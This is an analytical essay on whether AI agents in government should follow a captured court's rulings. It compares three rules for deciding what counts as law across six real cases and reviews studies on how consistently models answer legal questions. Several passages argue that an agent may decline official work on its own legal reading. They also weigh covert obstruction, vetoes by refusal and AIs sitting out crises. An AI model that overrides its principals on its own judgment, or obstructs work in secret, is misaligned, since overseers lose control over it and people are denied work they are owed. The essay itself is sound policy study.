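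Predicting how a court would rule has problems too, because many rules that bind a government never reach a court. It is also unclear what the agent may take into account in its prediction. O'Keefe and colleagues would not let it reason that it could bribe a judge, hide evidence or get a presidential pardon. They compare the agent to an American federal judge who has to guess how a state's highest court would apply state law. It would be improper for the federal judge to base that guess on the fact that the state judge with the swing vote takes bribes.

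If an agent should ignore bribery when predicting how a judge will rule, perhaps it should also ignore the capture of a court, as when a president replaces five judges. Bribery is a crime, while a government may replace judges by a procedure that looks valid. But in both cases the prediction changes for a reason that has nothing to do with the law. The agent could instead predict how the court would have ruled without the interference.

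The workshop participants also asked whether an agent should be, in O'Keefe and colleagues' words, "a textualist or a purposivist", and the question remains open. A textualist follows the words of a law, and a purposivist follows its purpose. The choice would decide some of the cases in earlier sections. In Ukraine, the text of the amendment procedure supports the 2010 annulment, but the procedure's purpose supports it much less, because the late changes to the draft were reportedly stylistic.

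Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, argues that an agent that follows the letter of the law will find loopholes, while one that follows its spirit has to make moral and social judgements, which brings back the problem of giving AI the right values. The second claim seems too strong in general, because lawyers often establish a law's purpose from evidence, as the Colorado judges did with the Senate exchange of 1866 about whether former rebels could become president. But the objection is good where the law itself refers to dignity or democracy, as the most important unamendable clauses do.

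Some participants suggested giving AI systems a fiduciary duty, like a trustee's, to the general public or even to "the Constitution". That would give an agent a reason not to treat a captured court's rulings as final, though someone would still have to say what the constitution requires. In the United States, the president can issue interpretations of the law that bind the executive branch. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether Congress could require AI agents to sometimes refuse to follow these interpretations. If it couldn't, the president's own lawyers could tell the agents what the law was, which would be an even weaker check than a captured court.

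### What the developers' documents say

AI companies already publish documents that describe how their models should behave. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) points out that obeying the law is not one of the "hard constraints" in the constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026. One of those constraints does forbid helping anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over society, but it is meant for flagrant cases. In less extreme cases, Claude is supposed to judge whether someone is gaining power openly and by a fair process, and whether elections, courts and the press can still hold them to account.

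Anthropic's document also warns that existing laws may fail to prevent harmful concentrations of power, and that new laws may make them more likely. The model may therefore consider the dangers that checks and balances protect people against, even where the law no longer requires those checks.

The December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec tells models not to engage in illegal activity. It also commits the company not to let people use its models for persecution, mass surveillance or eroding participation in civic processes, even where the conduct is legal.

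These documents would give an agent a reason to refuse even when a captured court has approved the action. In Bolivia, for example, an agent could have noted that voters had just rejected another term for Morales. But that reason comes from values that a company's employees wrote, and the law-following proposal was supposed to avoid relying on such values. It is also hard to predict how an agent would apply a standard like "fair process" in a case like Ukraine's.

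Kolt suggests that the law could take precedence over the rest of such a document. He builds on a remark by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that all AI models could in principle be required to start from the same overriding section. Giving the law precedence would make agents more predictable in a country with independent courts. But where courts are not independent, a section that only told agents to obey the law would remove the safeguard just when a government had changed the law to keep itself in power.

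### Three rules for deciding what is law

An agent that relies on law and not on a company's values still needs a rule for deciding what the law is. There are at least three plausible ones:

- Under the last-word rule, the AI accepts as law whatever the highest court now says.
- Under the own-reading rule, the AI applies the constitution's limits by its own interpretation, even if the court disagrees.
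- Under the settled-law rule, the AI applies the limits as courts had stated them before the incumbent changed the court. It uses outside legal bodies, such as the Venice Commission or a regional human rights court, as a check.

As long as nobody has interfered with the court, the settled-law rule works like the last-word rule, so the AI follows new rulings even when they are surprising. Once the incumbent has changed the court, the AI still follows rulings that fit the earlier law but declines to give effect to those that depart from it. Purging judges counts as changing the court, and so does rewriting the rules so that one side can choose judges alone, but filling a vacancy in the normal way does not. Sudden resignations followed by quick replacements also count unless there is a convincing innocent explanation.

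### The same request in six cases

Suppose a government office asks an AI agent to prepare the official act that carries out a court's decision. The table compares what the agent would do under each rule in six cases from earlier sections.

The third column gives the answer that seems best in hindsight. India's ruling limited a government that soon abused its powers, the European Court of Human Rights upheld Spain's ban, and Colombia's president accepted his defeat. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights later rejected the Bolivian judges' reasoning, and the US Supreme Court reversed Colorado's ruling. Ukraine's ruling is the hardest to judge. Parliament had broken the rules, but new judges gave the president powers that voters hadn't given him.

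| Case | Act to prepare | Best answer | Last-word rule | Own-reading rule | Settled-law rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India, 1973 | Notice that the 25th Amendment's ban on review is void | Help | Helps | Uncertain, may decline | Helps |
| Spain, 2003 | Order removing Batasuna from the register of parties | Help | Helps | Uncertain, may decline | Helps |
| Colombia, 2010 | Notice cancelling the referendum on a third term | Help | Helps | Helps | Helps |
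| Ukraine, 2010 | Decree applying the 1996 constitution again | Decline, narrowly | Helps | Uncertain, may help | Declines |
| Bolivia, 2017 | Registration of Morales as a candidate | Decline | Helps | Probably declines | Declines |
| Colorado, during the appeal | Order leaving Trump off the primary ballot | Wait | Waits | Uncertain, may act | Waits |
| Errors: helps or acts when it should not | | | 2 | Up to 3 | 0 |
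| Errors: declines when it should help | | | 0 | Up to 2 | 0 |

If one thinks Ukraine's ruling was sound, the last-word rule has only one error, and the settled-law rule has one refusal too many.

The last-word rule never obstructs an independent court, and it is the easiest of the three to predict and check. But both of its errors help a president escape limits on his power, and it would require an AI to accept any future ruling from a captured court, however extreme.

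Even this rule takes care to apply. In Spain, the Supreme Court's ruling had already taken effect, so the agent should act at once, even though Batasuna could still complain to the Constitutional Court. In Colorado, an agent that overlooked the suspension of the ruling would take Trump's name off the ballot too soon. The agent could draft the order in case the suspension ended, as long as it clearly marked the draft as not yet in force.

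The own-reading rule is hard to score because its results depend heavily on how the AI interprets the law. In India, a textualist AI could easily have agreed with the six dissenting judges and refused to publish the ruling that established the world's best-known judge-made limit on amendments. In Spain, some of Batasuna's replies to the evidence were good, and an AI that cared more about free speech might have accepted them.

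An AI that interpreted the law for itself could also do harm by helping. In Ukraine, it might apply the 1996 constitution because of the procedural defect. In Bolivia, it might rely on the word "only" in the American Convention on Human Rights, even though the constitution's own limit was plain. In Colorado, it might accept William Baude and Michael Stokes Paulsen's view that officials have to apply Section 3 themselves, and exclude Trump during the appeal. Colombia is the only safe case, because the referendum law had so many procedural defects that almost any reading leads to the same answer.

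The settled-law rule gives the best answer every time, but India shows that its name is slightly misleading. The 1973 judgment was not settled law, since it overruled a precedent and announced a new limit on parliament. An AI under this rule should still follow the judgment, because the government passed over the senior judges only after the court had ruled. If the rule protected only old and familiar law, the AI would refuse to carry out most important new rulings, including those against the government.

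In Ukraine's case, the AI would decline because new judges had joined the Court nine days before the ruling, and the Court had refused to review the same amendment in 2008. Checking the views of outside bodies would help much less. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe had criticised the amendment's procedure in 2005, which supports the annulment. The Venice Commission did not criticise the ruling until December 2010, two months after parliament had rewritten the main laws.

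The outside check works better in Bolivia. The Bolivian court had sat in its current form only since the 2011 judicial elections, which Morales's party had shaped, so it had little earlier case law of its own. But in 2008 the Inter-American Court had declined to treat the Convention's list of permitted restrictions as complete, and the AI could have cited that judgment on the day the Bolivian court ruled.

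The settled-law rule's clean record is less impressive than it looks, because the signs of a changed court were drawn partly from these same cases. In other cases, the rule produces errors in both directions. In Turkey, an AI that followed the law as it stood before the Constitutional Court was enlarged in 2010 might still apply the headscarf ruling and refuse to draft rules admitting women in headscarves to university. An AI following the rule might also obstruct an honest government that had replaced its predecessor's captured judges.

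The opposite error is likely when a leader captures the courts gradually. If Álvaro Uribe had governed Colombia for twelve years, he would have helped choose most of the judges by the normal procedure. Nothing would have triggered the settled-law rule, so the AI would have accepted the judges' permission for a fourth term.

Under a narrower version, the AI would decline only if the new ruling extends the incumbent's time in office, increases their powers or excludes their rivals. This corrects the error in the headscarf case and still gives the right answers for Ukraine and Bolivia, but it doesn't solve the problem of gradual capture.

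### How consistently models answer contested legal questions

All three rules require an AI that can read law, and the own-reading rule demands the most skill. Models have improved quickly at ordinary legal tasks. O'Keefe and colleagues note in the workshop report that GPT-5 scored almost 20 percentage points higher than GPT-3.5 on LegalBench, a set of legal tasks. OpenAI's o3 model earned several A+ grades on law school exams in 2025, whereas GPT-3.5 had earned no better than a B in 2022. But the hardest constitutional questions, unlike most exam questions, have no agreed way to mark the answers.

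The results on contested questions are worse. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025), Andrew Blair-Stanek and Benjamin Van Durme asked models which side should win on 500 questions from real cases. Even with randomness turned down as far as possible, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 sometimes picked different winners when asked the same question again.

Jonathan Choi, in *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges* (2025), found that language models' answers about the meaning of legal texts depended heavily on how he phrased the question and which model he used. He warned that judges could therefore pick whichever result they wanted. *Not Ready for the Bench* (2025), by Abhishek Purushothama and colleagues, also found that the format of a question could change a model's conclusion, and that models matched human judgements only weakly to moderately.

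In *Judge AI* (2025), Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that researchers had earlier given to American federal judges. The model followed precedent regardless of how sympathetic the defendant seemed, while the judges had mostly been swayed by sympathy rather than precedent. In *Silicon Formalism* (2026), Posner and Saran reported that GPT-5 gave the legally prescribed answer more consistently than judges did.

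These findings are compatible, because a model can apply a clear rule reliably and still be inconsistent when the law is unclear, as it was for at least some of the judges in India in 1973 and Colorado in 2023. The strong preference for formal rules is also a reason to worry about the own-reading rule. That preference might lead a model to accept Ukraine's annulment because of the procedural defect, and to reject India's doctrine because nothing in the text supports it.

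*Can AI agents make law?* (Ricaud and Galushko, 2026) provides some indirect evidence that the choice of model matters. Six families of models drafted constitutions for an imaginary community of AI agents. In each of the 40 sessions, a single model played all the characters in a debate. Every session produced a ban on "digital slavery", but beyond a common core the constitutions' priorities varied by model. Half of one family's clauses concerned freedom of thought and expression, compared with only 12 per cent of another's. Drafting a constitution is different from interpreting one, but if models differ this much in interpretation too, the limits on amendment might depend on which company's model a ministry had bought.

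Many of the models in these experiments are now old, and newer ones may be steadier. But none of these studies tests whether a model can judge if an incumbent has changed a court, which is the ability the settled-law rule depends on most.

Greater consistency would also risk what Kolt calls a "legal monoculture", in which many agents built on a few models share the same legal views and mistakes. Faced with Ukraine's ruling, a thousand copies of one model might all refuse or all comply, whereas human officials would have disagreed. O'Keefe and colleagues have a similar worry about the last-word rule, since a single trial judge's ruling might change the behaviour of every law-following agent in the country. They suggest that randomly chosen panels of judges should decide disputes about the law for agents. This would spread the power among more judges, but it only works while most judges are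 independent.

### A court without a mandate

An AI that declines to carry out a court's ruling seems to have overruled the court, although nobody appointed it as a judge and nobody can appeal against its refusal. This is a strong objection to the own-reading rule, under which the AI may prefer its own view to that of any court, even an independent one. The settled-law rule is easier to defend, because the AI applies what earlier judges decided. But the AI still has to decide to disregard the present judges, and a government could reasonably ask who gave it the authority to do that.

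One answer is to distinguish declining to help from acting against the government. An AI that declines, like a human clerk who does the same, is not acting as a court, because a court's judgment binds other people and the AI only withholds its own work. It should say openly that it is declining and which earlier ruling it relies on, and an official can then prepare the document instead. In Bolivia, the AI would refuse to prepare Morales's registration, but it would not remove his name from the ballot, leak the file, secretly delay the work or lock anyone out of the system.

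The right to resist in Article 20(4) of the German Basic Law goes much further, and it would be a bad model for AI. An AI that wrongly decided nothing else could save the constitution might do enormous damage, and the evidence on consistency gives little reason to trust an AI with that decision.

Declining to act can still help one side. O'Keefe and colleagues quote *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and others, which suggests that military AIs could respond to ambiguous constitutional crises by "sitting them out" and leaving them to human soldiers. That would be sensible if generals were fighting over an unclear succession. But if the AIs had refused to carry out India's 1973 ruling because it was controversial, they would have helped the government that wanted to ignore it. An AI therefore needs a reason to decline a court's ruling, whether the court is independent or captured.

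The distinction between declining and acting also depends on having people who can do the work when an AI declines. If AI agents run most of a ministry and nobody else knows how to register a candidate, their refusal to register one is in effect a veto. Hart argued that law ultimately rests on what officials accept. If he was right, and most officials are copies of a few models, the companies that train those models, or the governments that regulate those companies, will have great influence over what counts as law. Using several different models would reduce this influence, as would keeping enough trained staff to do the essential work by hand.

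Keeping those staff also lets a ruler easily get around an AI's refusal. Someone could type Morales's registration in an hour, so refusing to do it would achieve very little. A refusal matters more when a task would otherwise need many people, such as monitoring millions of people or processing the dismissal of thousands of officials. Kolt warns that AI could enforce the law so thoroughly that people who challenge an unjust law are punished before they can bring their case to court.
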